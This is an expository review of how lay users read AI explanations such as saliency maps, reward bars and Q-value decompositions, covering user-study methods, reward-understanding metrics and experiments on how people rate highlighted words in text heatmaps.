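# How lay users interpret AI explanations such as saliency maps and reward displays

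## What saliency maps and reward displays tell a viewer

Many AI systems are too complex for anyone, even their developers, to follow how an input leads to an output. Explainable AI research tries to make this process easier to understand, usually by adding something to the output that a person can look at. One of the most common additions is the saliency map, or heatmap, which colours parts of the input, such as pixels in a photograph, words in a review or objects on a game screen, by how much they influenced the output. Reward displays are used for systems that act rather than classify. They show either the goals the designers built the system to pursue or the gains and losses the system predicts from an action.

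Saliency maps and reward displays are often shown to lay users, people without training in AI. Researchers were slow to ask whether those people understand a display as its makers intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, noted that research on language-processing systems generally assumed they did. To judge whether someone has read a display correctly, we first need to know what it contains, which is mostly simple arithmetic.

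### Saliency maps

The easiest way to make a saliency map is perturbation, which changes one part of the input at a time, runs the model again, and colours that part by how much the output changes. For example, a classifier might output +1 if a photograph contains a robin and −1 if it does not. Hiding the robin should change the output, and hiding a patch of sky should not, so the map shows the robin in bright colours and the sky in dark ones.

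Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play old video games. An agent is an AI system that chooses a series of actions in an environment; here it receives the screen and picks a move. The researchers blurred a small patch of the screen, compared the agent's output before and after, and took half the squared difference as the patch's score. In Pong, blurring the patch around the ball makes the ball's position uncertain. If the agent's preferences among its moves then shift a lot, the ball gets a strong colour.

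The choice of blur matters because a plain grey square, which would also hide the ball, would add new edges and a new colour. Greydanus and colleagues warn that such a square might make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. So "this part mattered" always means that the output changed when that part was altered in one particular way.

The scores can also come from gradient methods, which use the network's internal calculations to measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel, or from attention methods, which read off the weights that some networks give to different regions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 15 works that use attention to make saliency maps for agents, 10 that use perturbation and 7 that use gradients. The resulting maps can look much alike, and a lay viewer cannot tell which method produced them.

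### Rewards, Q-values and reward bars

Agents of this kind learn from rewards, numbers that go up when something desirable happens and down when something undesirable does. The reward function is the formula that assigns these numbers to situations or actions. The goal of training is to find a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation, that maximizes total reward over time.

A common form of the reward function is R(s) = w·Φ(s), which Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) use to explain rewards to people in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Here, s is the situation, Φ(s) is a list of its features (measurable facts about it), and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The reward is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. If a war game gives damage to enemies a weight of 1 and damage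 to friends a weight of −2, a situation with 10 points of enemy damage and 4 points of friendly damage scores 10 − 8 = 2. A viewer who sees the weights can work out that one point of harm to a friend cancels two points of harm to an enemy. According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), designers still choose linear functions partly because they are readable in this way and easier to compute.

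The reward function scores the current situation, but a good choice of action also depends on future rewards. The agent therefore uses a Q-value, written Q(s,a), which is the total future reward it expects if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. The agent takes the available action with the highest Q-value. These values are estimates learned from experience, and they can be wrong.

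A Q-value on its own gives a viewer very little. It shows that the agent prefers one action, and by how much, but nothing about the costs and benefits behind the preference. Reward decomposition is a way around this. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, had their agent keep a separate account for each of six types of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or the destruction of a friendly one. For each type c the agent learns a component Q_c(s,a), which counts rewards of that type only. Since the total reward is the sum of the types, the Q-value is the sum of the components:

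Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

A set of reward bars for an action shows each reward component as a bar. The bars add up exactly to the number the agent acts on.

A tall bar for enemy damage means that the agent predicts a lot of reward from enemy damage after this action. Viewers can easily misread the bar as a weight, meaning how important the designers made enemy damage in the game. Even a type of reward with a very large weight will have no visible bar if the agent predicts that none of it will come up.

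### One decision worked through

Take an invented case in which an agent controls a tank and has to choose which of two enemy forts to attack.

| Action | Enemy damage | Enemy destroyed | Friendly damage | Total (Q-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +60 | +50 | −30 | 80 |
| B | +40 | +20 | −5 | 55 |

The bars show that the agent picks A despite the risk to its friends. A loses 25 more points than B for friendly damage but earns 50 more from the enemy. Some displays plot only the differences between the bars for A and B, which here are +20, +30 and −25. This gives the viewer less to look at but hides the sizes of the original bars.

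The saliency map is calculated by changing one input, such as a fort's health, and running the agent again. If the value of attack A drops from 80 to 68, the fort's health has a saliency of 12. If the value rises to 92 instead, the saliency is also 12, because the calculation ignores the direction of the change. (The score for the Atari agents, half the squared difference, would be 72 in both cases.) The fort therefore gets the same colour whether the change made attack A look worse or better.

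Designers can make saliency maps that keep the sign of each object's effect. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, erased whole objects from the screen of the game Ms. Pac-Man and subtracted the new Q-value from the old one. A positive result marked a "good" object, whose presence raises the expected reward, and a negative result marked a "bad" one.

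In the example, action A at 68 still beats action B at 55, so if nothing else changed, the agent would have done the same thing. But if the change had also raised B to 70, the agent would have switched to B, and the map for A would still show 12. A bright colour on such a map means that the number for that action changed. A viewer who takes it to mean "without this, the agent would have acted differently" is inferring more than the map shows.

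### What each display leaves out

A saliency map shows which parts of an input influenced a model's output and by how much, but not the direction of the influence or why those parts mattered. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps over images, Müller (2024) writes that the maps can show where a model finds its information but not what it does with it.

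People who see a saliency map tend to supply their own reason for the pattern it shows. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall to get the ball behind it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) start from a map of such an agent with a bright patch on the tunnel. A viewer would naturally conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers mirrored the wall, and in another version mirrored the ball and paddle too, and the pattern did not carry over. The viewer had added the explanation about tunnels to a map that accurately recorded a calculation.

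In a second game, Amidar, saliency maps highlighted the on-screen score almost as strongly as the player's own figure. When Atrey and colleagues altered the score in several ways, the agent played worse by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. Similar maps can therefore accompany quite different behaviour. Researchers also read too much into these maps. In 11 research papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these went on to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three were backed by any further experiment. Lay viewers have less information than those researchers, so they are unlikely to be more careful.

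Reward bars have nearly the opposite limitation. They give a kind of reason, the expected gains and losses, but do not show which inputs produced it. In the invented example, a viewer cannot tell whether the −30 comes from a friendly fort's position, its low health or something in a far corner of the map. The bars also leave out timing. The +50 might arrive on the next move or much later, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) proposes splitting Q-values by future time step for this reason. The bars do not show chance either, so a certain gain of 50 looks the same as an even chance of 100 or nothing.

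In principle, the two displays complement each other, since saliency maps concern the inputs to a decision and reward displays concern the results the agent expects from it. Anderson and colleagues therefore computed a saliency map for each bar in the reward display.

### Comprehension and faithfulness

A display can fail in two ways, which discussions of explainable AI often confuse. The viewer can misread the explanation, which is a failure of comprehension, or the explanation can misrepresent what the model does, which is a failure of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. That distinction is still standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats it and adds that researchers can assess faithfulness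 only through indirect measures, because they cannot directly observe the model's decision-making.

A viewer's comprehension of a saliency map is separate from the map's faithfulness to the model. Suppose a model labels a film review as positive, and the saliency map colours the word "the" strongly and the word "wonderful" hardly at all. If the colours came from a random number generator, the map is unfaithful, but a viewer who says that "the" mattered most according to the map has still read it correctly. If the model did rely on "the", through some quirk of its training data, the same map is faithful. A viewer who then decides that "wonderful" must have determined the label, because it would for any human reader, has misread the map.

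Schuff and colleagues showed people random scores and asked how important a given word was to the model. They chose random scores because a real model's reasoning may not make sense either. A study of comprehension can use random scores because it compares people's answers with the display. Tests of faithfulness can be run without human participants. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five ways of making maps purely by computation, checking, for instance, whether a map depended on what the agent had learned.

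A heatmap can help users without showing how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting the model's errors.

A viewer comes away with a mental model, their own account of how the system works, which they use to explain and predict its behaviour. Anderson and colleagues treat prediction as the mark of a very good mental model. But the first viewer of the film review read the random map correctly and still formed a false mental model. If that person then predicts the system's behaviour badly, the error is not evidence that they misread the map.

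### Who counts as a lay user

The lay users in these studies are mostly crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and students outside computer science. Anderson and colleagues screened more strictly than most, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Even so, of their 124 participants at Oregon State University, 63 were in engineering and 97 had experience with real-time strategy games, the genre their test game imitated. Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at the same university. Schuff and colleagues used 50 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk was also the main source of lay participants in the studies Müller reviewed. At least 61.8% of those studies used laypeople, and another 16.2% gave no information about their participants.

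Researchers sometimes have to guess whether a study's participants are lay users. When Peters and Carman (2023) sorted user studies by type of participant in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, they had to count crowdworkers and students as lay users if a study gave no further details about them, although such a crowdworker may well be a programmer. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found that only 34 of 121 user studies reported what their participants knew about AI. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), most studies that do report expertise rely on participants' ratings of themselves, and crowdworkers may interact with a system less, and more quickly, than other users would.

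These samples leave out many people who might need an explanation. A crowdworker paid to rate saliency maps has no personal stake in the answer, unlike a patient or someone denied a loan. Older people are probably underrepresented too. In the 2025 survey, the average age was about 35 across the 28 studies that gave a mean age, and half of all the studies reported no ages.

Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 papers with user studies and found that 48.1% did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 81.3% had only participants from Western, industrialised, rich countries. Culture could affect how people read the displays. Psychologists have found that people in countries such as the United States tend to explain behaviour by what goes on inside a person, while people in India, Korea or China more often point to roles,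 norms and circumstances. Saliency maps are explanations of the first kind because they refer to factors inside the model. None of the 206 papers compared the two groups, so it is unknown whether people used to the second kind read saliency maps differently.

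## How researchers test whether someone has understood an explanation

Researchers can't observe comprehension directly, so they ask people to do something with an explanation and infer from the result how well they understood it. Most papers on explainable AI don't include such a test. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested a test on people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, contained one.

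The true share is almost certainly higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and its terms included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not the very common "user study". *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), which did include that phrase among its search terms, had already collected 97 papers with user studies three years earlier. Smaller surveys also give higher rates. Suh and colleagues cite one by Nauta and colleagues in which one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences tested a method on users, and another in which 8 of 25 papers on explaining agents did so. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a third, in which 16 of 74 papers on agents included user studies. So perhaps a fifth to a third of papers include a test on people, which is still low for a field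 meant to help people understand.

Some tests of understanding are very weak. Suh and colleagues found that in many of the 128 papers they examined, researchers simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors. Thirteen of the papers did not report how many people took part.

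### Predicting what the system will do

In a prediction task, the participant sees a situation and an explanation and says what the system will do next. If the system is an agent, the participant usually chooses from a list of possible moves and is scored on how often their choice matches the agent's real move. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend tests like this because they measure what people can do with an explanation rather than what they think of it. Next-move prediction is easy to score and suits most games, but it is awkward when an agent has hundreds of possible moves.

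Someone who knows the game can often predict the agent's next move by guessing a sensible one, without looking at the display, so a high score may have little to do with the explanation. Researchers can correct for this by showing a comparison group the same situations without an explanation and attributing only the difference in scores to the explanation. The display also can't name the agent's next move, since that would give away the answer.

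Someone who can predict an agent's next move may not understand how it uses thousands of moves to reach a goal. Gyevnar and Towers therefore suggest asking people what the goal is. The researchers train several agents in the same game, each with a different reward function, and show participants an explanation from one of them. There is an objectively right answer because the researchers chose the reward function. They also propose asking which change to the situation would make the agent act differently, or what the agent's next sub-goal is, though there is no agreed way to establish an agent's sub-goal.

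Towers and colleagues ran the goal test with 100 people from North America and the UK. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. The first earned rewards for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and ghosts, and the third for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly. Each participant saw four kinds of display and answered four questions about each. Random guessing would get 25% right.

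| Display | Correct goals | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the agent's next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People who saw the saliency map did slightly worse than chance, and for all four goals the most popular answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, 37 of 100 answers were that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks rely on different parts of the screen for the same goal, so viewers infer the goal that would make the highlighted parts important to a person. These results do not show that viewers misread the map, because it was designed to show what influenced the next move and may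 not contain enough information to identify the goal.

The reward display did better on average, but mainly because of one goal. Participants identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time and were close to chance on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a viewer could pick it out from the minus signs without understanding the rest of the chart.

### Descriptions, ratings and guesses

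Researchers can also ask participants to describe in their own words how the system works, then score each answer with a rubric, a list of ideas that a good answer might contain. Anderson and colleagues used one with 18 codes. The advantage over multiple-choice questions is that participants have to produce the ideas themselves. But they can earn points by repeating labels from the screen. Someone who has just seen bars labeled "enemy damage" and "friendly damage" can write that the agent considers both, and a lenient grader may accept this as understanding. Low scores are also ambiguous, because some participants understand more than they bother to type.

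Ratings of perceived importance are more direct. Participants look at a saliency map and rate how much a particular word or region mattered to the model, as in the study by Schuff and colleagues, and researchers compare each rating with the score the map displayed. Because the right answer is on the screen, this comes close to measuring comprehension alone. However, it does not show what participants think "mattered" means. A participant could rate every word accurately and still believe that all the coloured words pushed the model towards labelling a film review "positive", even though an unsigned map does not show the direction of a word's influence.

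For images, researchers sometimes hide the model's answer and ask people to guess it from the heatmap. The score is the share of guesses that match the model's label. If the map highlights a red breast and a small beak, for example, most people will say "robin". A high score means that people can recognise the highlighted region, which they could do without knowing that the colours stand for influence on the model. A map that just traced the outline of the main object would also score well, whether or not the model had used that object.

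### Quizzes and unspecified information

In a quiz, participants mark statements about the display true or false, which tests whether they can read what an explanation shows. Researchers often use short quizzes to decide who may take part. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, removed everyone who missed any of five questions about the instructions, and Towers and colleagues removed people who got both of their two opening questions wrong. This removes careless participants, but also people who were trying and found the instructions confusing, so the remaining sample probably understands explanations better than the public would.

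A person can pass an ordinary quiz and still believe things that were not in the explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested for this by adding a third answer, "cannot infer from the explanation". The participants were 200 UK crowdworkers, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Each participant read about a model that uses seven measurements, such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone has a high or low risk of a chronic disease.

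Everyone saw four types of explanation, each for a different patient and disease:

- *Feature importance* was a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- A *decision surface* was a plot of how one patient's result would change if two measurements changed and the others stayed the same.
- A *counterfactual* was a sentence giving a small change that would have led to a different result, for instance that a patient with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30 would have been low risk.
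- *Model architecture* was the model itself, drawn as a decision tree or written out as an equation with a table of its coefficients.

The researchers chose simple models whose workings they could check. This guaranteed that every explanation was faithful, so any false belief had to come from the reader.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false, but didn't give enough information to judge the other, which was on a related matter. With the bar chart, for example, the second statement was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk. Like most saliency maps, the chart showed the importance of these inputs but not the direction of their effect, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

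Participants did fairly well on information the explanations gave. They were right 85% of the time for the decision surface, 68% for feature importance, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model architecture. They did much worse on information the explanations left out. Their best result was 39%, for the counterfactual, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, and they scored significantly lower with the other explanations. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements each participant saw, but they chose it less than twice on average. Part of the reason may be habit, since every question in an ordinary quiz has an answer.

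Participants who scored well on questions about what an explanation stated were not significantly better at noticing what it left out. Confidence was also an unreliable sign of understanding. On questions about stated information, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. But when information about feature importance or model architecture was missing, people who wrongly thought the explanation gave an answer were more confident than those who realised it did not.

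Xuan and colleagues found that, for all four types of explanation, people were better at reading what was shown than at noticing what was missing. They also conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are more misleading, but this is less secure because their data only partly support it. The counterfactual was hard to understand and misled fewer people, as the claim predicts. But the model architecture was the hardest to understand, and the statistical analysis showed no significant difference between it and the two easy explanations in how often people noticed missing information. The test statements also differed from one explanation to the next, so some may just have been trickier.

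It is also unclear whether all the participants should count as lay users, because 37.5% had been in explainable AI studies before. Xuan and colleagues report that these participants understood the stated information better, but the effect appears only in a model that adjusts for education and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages for the two groups were almost identical, at 2.50 and 2.51 correct answers out of 4.

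### Asking people whether they understood

The simplest method is to ask people how well they understood. Many studies draw on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, published by Hoffman and colleagues in 2018, in which people rate, among other things, whether an explanation is understandable and meets their needs. Silva and colleagues object that its creators did not design it for people without training. Gyevnar and Towers add that such ratings can change with the wording of the question and the mix of people who answer it. In their view, the ratings are useful for learning what people prefer, but researchers often treat a good rating as proof that an explanation works.

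People commonly believe they understand something in far more depth than they do, a tendency psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Xuan and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues that looked for the same illusion in explainable AI. Participants saw explanations of single predictions, drew conclusions from them about the model as a whole, and overestimated how much they had learned. This mistake is easy to make with a saliency map, which applies to only one input.

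In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, participants' ratings of their own understanding put the four displays in a different order than their performance did. Participants rated their understanding almost equally for the video and for the sentence stating the next move (3.56 and 3.50 out of 5), but they identified the goal nearly twice as often with the video. The reward display got the lowest rating of the four but the second-best score.

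People's confidence in a single answer predicted its accuracy a little better, but only for some displays. With the video, people were right 31% of the time when they felt unconfident and 60% when they felt very confident. With the sentence, the very confident answers were the least accurate, at 21%. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and 24% of those were correct. Towers and colleagues note that in two earlier studies of agents trained on different reward functions, participants also performed poorly while feeling highly confident.

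Four questions per display is very few for judging any one participant, and several participants said the displays or the task confused them. The ratings and the scores also measure different things. A participant may well have fully understood a sentence such as "the agent will move left" and rated it highly, even though it was little use for working out the goal. The rating question did ask how well the explanation helped them understand the goal, but participants may not have distinguished this from understanding the explanation itself.

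Other evidence gives more support to self-reports. In the disease study, people found feature importance and the decision surface easiest to understand, and they were also most often right about what these explanations stated. Their ratings were unreliable only as a guide to what they had wrongly read into the explanations.

Silva and colleagues tried to build a better questionnaire. They had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions about short passages of text with help from a virtual assistant. The assistant suggested answers and, for most participants, gave one of seven kinds of explanation. Participants then rated the assistant on a long list of statements. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike, and identified three themes: transparency, usability and simulatability (how well a person can anticipate what the system will do).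 Answers within each theme were consistent, with reliability scores above 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Participants who gave higher ratings also tended to do better on the task.

That last result may not support self-reports, because people who knew they had done well may have rated the assistant more generously. Participants saw the correct answer and a running total of their score after every question, and they filled in the questionnaire at the end. The study also measured performance as accuracy with an assistant's help, which can rise because the assistant gives good suggestions. Gyevnar and Towers similarly point out that people and agents scored as a team can do well without anyone having understood an explanation.

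### Measuring the effort with the NASA Task Load Index

Two people can reach the same understanding with different amounts of effort, and an explanation that takes too much effort may not get read. Sanneman and colleagues define mental workload as the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and those a person has available. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX). Immediately after a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. Researchers combine the ratings into one score, and a higher score means a heavier workload.

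The index is a self-report, but it is more reliable than most ratings of understanding. Researchers have used and validated it in many fields, and people can judge how hard they worked better than they can judge whether they were right. Researchers can also measure effort by giving people a second task at the same time and seeing how much their performance drops. Another option is to record heart rate, skin responses and eye movements, though the equipment is intrusive and hard to use outside a laboratory.

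Some researchers use the time people take to answer as a rough measure of understanding. Gyevnar and Towers describe this measure as easy to collect and very noisy. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants took about the same time to give right and wrong answers with three of the four displays. With the fourth, a sentence stating the next move, they took longer to give right answers, perhaps because they had to imagine which goal the move would serve.

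A low workload score is a good sign only if people also understood the explanation. The score may be low because they ignored most of the explanation, or because it contained almost nothing, like a heatmap in a single colour. Sanneman and colleagues therefore measured both workload and understanding when they compared explanations with different amounts of detail. They report that earlier studies had mixed results on workload. Some found that explanations reduced it by making important information easier to access, while others found an increase or little change.

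### Four measures of reward understanding

Understanding a reward function involves knowing what it rewards and how the agent will act as a result. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four tests that cover both. All four compare the person's answers with the agent's actual reward function, which must be linear.

A hypothetical delivery robot has a reward function with three features. It gives the most weight to pedestrian safety, then speed, then saving battery. A person could know six items about this function: the three features and three rankings (safety above speed, safety above battery, and speed above battery).

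**Free response.** The person describes how the robot makes decisions and how important each factor is. Researchers turn the description into a set of features and rankings, H, and compare it with the agent's own set, A:

FR = |H ∩ A| / |H ∪ A|

The score is the number of items that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the person believes that the robot values safety most, then speed, then low noise, which also makes six items. Three of them match (safety, speed, and safety above speed), and the two sets together contain 6 + 6 − 3 = 9 different items, so the score is 3/9 = 0.33.

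This score seems harsh for someone who got the two most important features right and in the right order. It is low because the one wrong feature also makes two rankings wrong. A person who names all three real features in reverse order, with battery first and safety last, makes a much more serious error but also gets 3/9, for three shared features and no shared rankings. The score therefore doesn't distinguish someone who missed the least important feature from someone who thinks the robot gives pedestrian safety the lowest priority.

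**Feature selection.** The person gets a list of possible features, only some of which the robot uses. They pick the ones they think matter and give them relative weights. The scoring formula is the same. Recognising a feature is easier than recalling it, so the same person might spot battery on the list and drop noise. If they mistakenly put battery above speed, their answer and the correct one share five items out of seven, for a score of 0.71.

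Dividing by the number of items that appear in either set discourages people from ticking every box. If the list has six features, someone who ticks them all has 6 features and 15 rankings in their set. Even if these include all six of the robot's items, the score is only 6/21, or 0.29.

**Preference questions.** The person sees several possible routes and picks the one that is best according to the robot's reward function. The score is the share of questions they get right:

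PE = correct choices / number of questions

A person who answers seven of ten questions correctly scores 0.7, but guessing would score about 0.5 if each question offers two routes. If the routes are all equally safe, a person can also choose correctly without knowing that the robot takes safety into account. Sanneman and Shah therefore planned to select the questions whose answers would reveal the most about the person's beliefs.

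**Best demonstration.** The person plans what they think is the ideal route, and the researchers calculate how much reward it would earn under the robot's real reward function. The shortfall from the best possible route is called regret. Dividing it by the best possible reward normalises it, and subtracting the result from 1 makes higher scores better:

BD = 1 − (R(best) − R(person)) / R(best)

If the best route earns 50 and the person's route earns 40, the score is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. As with the preference questions, people can score well by using common sense, because a short and safe route is a reasonable guess for almost any delivery robot. People who did understand the explanation can also score badly, because, as Sanneman and Shah point out, a person may know every feature and weight and still be unable to turn them into a good plan.

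The formula also has a technical flaw, which shows up when rewards are negative. If the best possible route earns −10 and the person's route earns −20, the score comes out as 2, better than perfect. In their 2023 experiments, Sanneman and colleagues divided by the gap between the best and the worst possible reward instead:

BD = 1 − (R(best) − R(person)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

The delivery score stays at 0.8 if the worst route earns 0. If the worst route earns 30, the same plan scores only 0.5, because it earned half of the possible gain over that route. Scores from the two versions are comparable only if the worst possible reward is zero.

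The researchers also changed how they scored features in the 2023 experiments. Participants ranked a fixed list of features, and the researchers applied the overlap formula to the rankings alone. A completely reversed order now scores 0, which removes the problem with the free-response example. But chance strongly affects scores when the list is short. Three features have only six possible orders, and someone who picked one at random would score 0.4 on average.

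All four original measures normally run from 0 to 1, so Sanneman and Shah proposed adding them up. Free response and feature selection form a feature score, and preference questions and best demonstration form a policy score. The person in the example gets 0.33 + 0.71 = 1.05 for features (after rounding) and 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 for policy, or 2.55 out of 4 overall.

The grouping of reward-understanding measures proposed in 2021 rested on reasoning alone. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, later tested four such measures with human participants and ran a factor analysis on the scores. The analysis found two components, whereas the scores would be expected to rise and fall together if reward understanding were a single ability. *Feature alignment* is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and *policy alignment* is how similar their choices of action are.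 Both names use "alignment" because the same measures can also check whether an agent has correctly learned what a person wants.

Sanneman and colleagues observe that researchers have not validated most measures of understanding in this field through experiments with people. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on how agents learn human values, mentions only two studies in which people examined parts of a system or interacted with it to assess alignment, and the factor analysis is one of them.

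Because understanding has two components, a person can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Someone who scores 0.33 for describing the delivery robot's priorities and 0.8 for planning its route understands the priorities poorly but has a fairly good idea of what to do. Results from a study that measures only one component should not count as evidence about the other. In one of the 2023 experiments, for example, explanations that preserved more information about the rewards improved people's feature rankings but had no clear effect on their demonstrations.

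## How people read highlighted words

In a heatmap over text, a redder word is one that influenced the model more. Schuff and colleagues tested whether people read heatmaps this way by checking whether anything besides colour affected their ratings of a word's importance.

### Rating one word at a time

The 50 crowdworkers each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, with words coloured in shades of red. The colours supposedly showed which words had mattered to an AI system that judges whether a review is positive or negative. For one randomly chosen word in each sentence, participants rated how important they thought it was to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The researchers dropped 58 of the 7,500 ratings, mostly because the answer had taken a minute or longer. They included no practice round because they wanted to see whether ratings changed with experience.

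The colours were random and differed for each participant. With a real system, words such as "horrible" would usually be red, so a high rating could come from either the colour or the word. With random colours, "horrible" is as likely to be pale as "the". If people still rate it higher than other words of the same shade, something about the word itself must be the reason.

Words differ in many ways at once, though. Long words also tend to be rarer, for example, so comparing the average ratings of long and short words would mix up length and rarity. The researchers dealt with this by fitting a statistical model, an ordinal generalised additive mixed model, to all the ratings together. It assumes that each person has a hidden, continuous sense of how important a word is, and that this sense is a sum:

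hidden importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + adjustment for the person

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. The adjustment allows for people who rate everything highly or respond unusually strongly to colour. Six cut-offs then turn the hidden number into a rating. A number below −1 becomes a 1, a number between −1 and 1.31 becomes a 2, and so on, up to a 7 for numbers above 9.22. The cut-offs are about two units apart, so a factor has to move the hidden number by about that much to change a rating by one point.

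This method can show that people rate two words of the same shade of red differently for reasons unrelated to the shade, but it cannot show that any particular rating is wrong, because no shade has a correct rating.

### What moved the ratings

Colour had by far the largest effect. Going from white to full red moved the hidden number by more than ten units, enough to take a rating from the bottom of the scale to the top. Five other factors also had statistically significant effects:

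- *Word length.* Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell.
- *Sentence length.* Words got lower ratings in longer sentences.
- *Sentiment.* Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than fairly neutral ones.
- *Saliency rank.* This is a word's place when all the words in its sentence are ordered by colour. The same red got a lower rating if other words were redder.
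- *Position in the session.* Ratings crept up over the 150 sentences and had not levelled off by the end.

The researchers repeated the study in German, with 25 participants, 3,750 ratings and a supposed fact-checking system. Colour, word length, sentence length and position in the session again affected the ratings, but some of the curves had different shapes. Ratings rose with word length up to about 15 characters and then levelled off, perhaps because German words are longer, and the drift over the session stopped about halfway through. Saliency rank had no significant effect, and the researchers did not test sentiment.

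A word's position in the sentence, its capitalisation and its grammatical role significantly affected scores in German but not in English. Words in full capitals scored 1.9 units higher than lower-case words, though with a wide margin of error, and words with a capital first letter scored 0.4 higher. Time expressions such as "today" scored 1.7 units above punctuation marks, and numbers 1.4 above.

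Random colours help to isolate causes, but real explanations may have different patterns. In a further English study, 60 new participants gave 9,000 ratings of review sentences scored with integrated gradients. This method adds up a model's sensitivity to each word as the input changes step by step from a blank to the full sentence. A third of the ratings were for ordinary heatmaps and the rest for two redesigned displays. On the ordinary heatmaps, word length and saliency rank again affected the ratings. So did how common a word is, which had made no difference before. Sentence length, sentiment and position in the session had no significant effect. This is only weak evidence that they don't matter, because 3,000 ratings cannot reveal effects as small as 7,500 can, and sentiment came close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, with p = 0.06.

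### Why two words of the same colour get different ratings

Schuff and colleagues propose three causes: people project their own reasoning onto the model, their visual perception distorts the colours, and their ratings change as they gain experience.

Projection would be a case of attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Instead of working out which words influenced the model, they would consider which words would influence their own judgment. The effect of sentiment fits this idea, since emotional words are the ones a person would use to judge a review. The German results for dates and numbers fit too, because a person checking facts would look at those first.

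Participants' comments are consistent with this. One person rated a red full stop 3 and wrote that they were unsure why it would be important. A German participant rated a symbol 2 and commented that the AI had scored it too highly. Another gave a 1 to what they considered a mere grammatical mark, of little or no relevance to an AI.

But some of these low ratings may reflect disagreement with the AI rather than misreading. The person who thought the AI had scored the symbol too highly had evidently read the colour correctly. Participants rated how important they *thought* the word was, and someone who understood the display could still reasonably doubt that a full stop affected the decision. A second question about what the display showed would have distinguished these participants from those who misread the colour. Better colours could reduce misreading, but they will do little to resolve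 disagreement.

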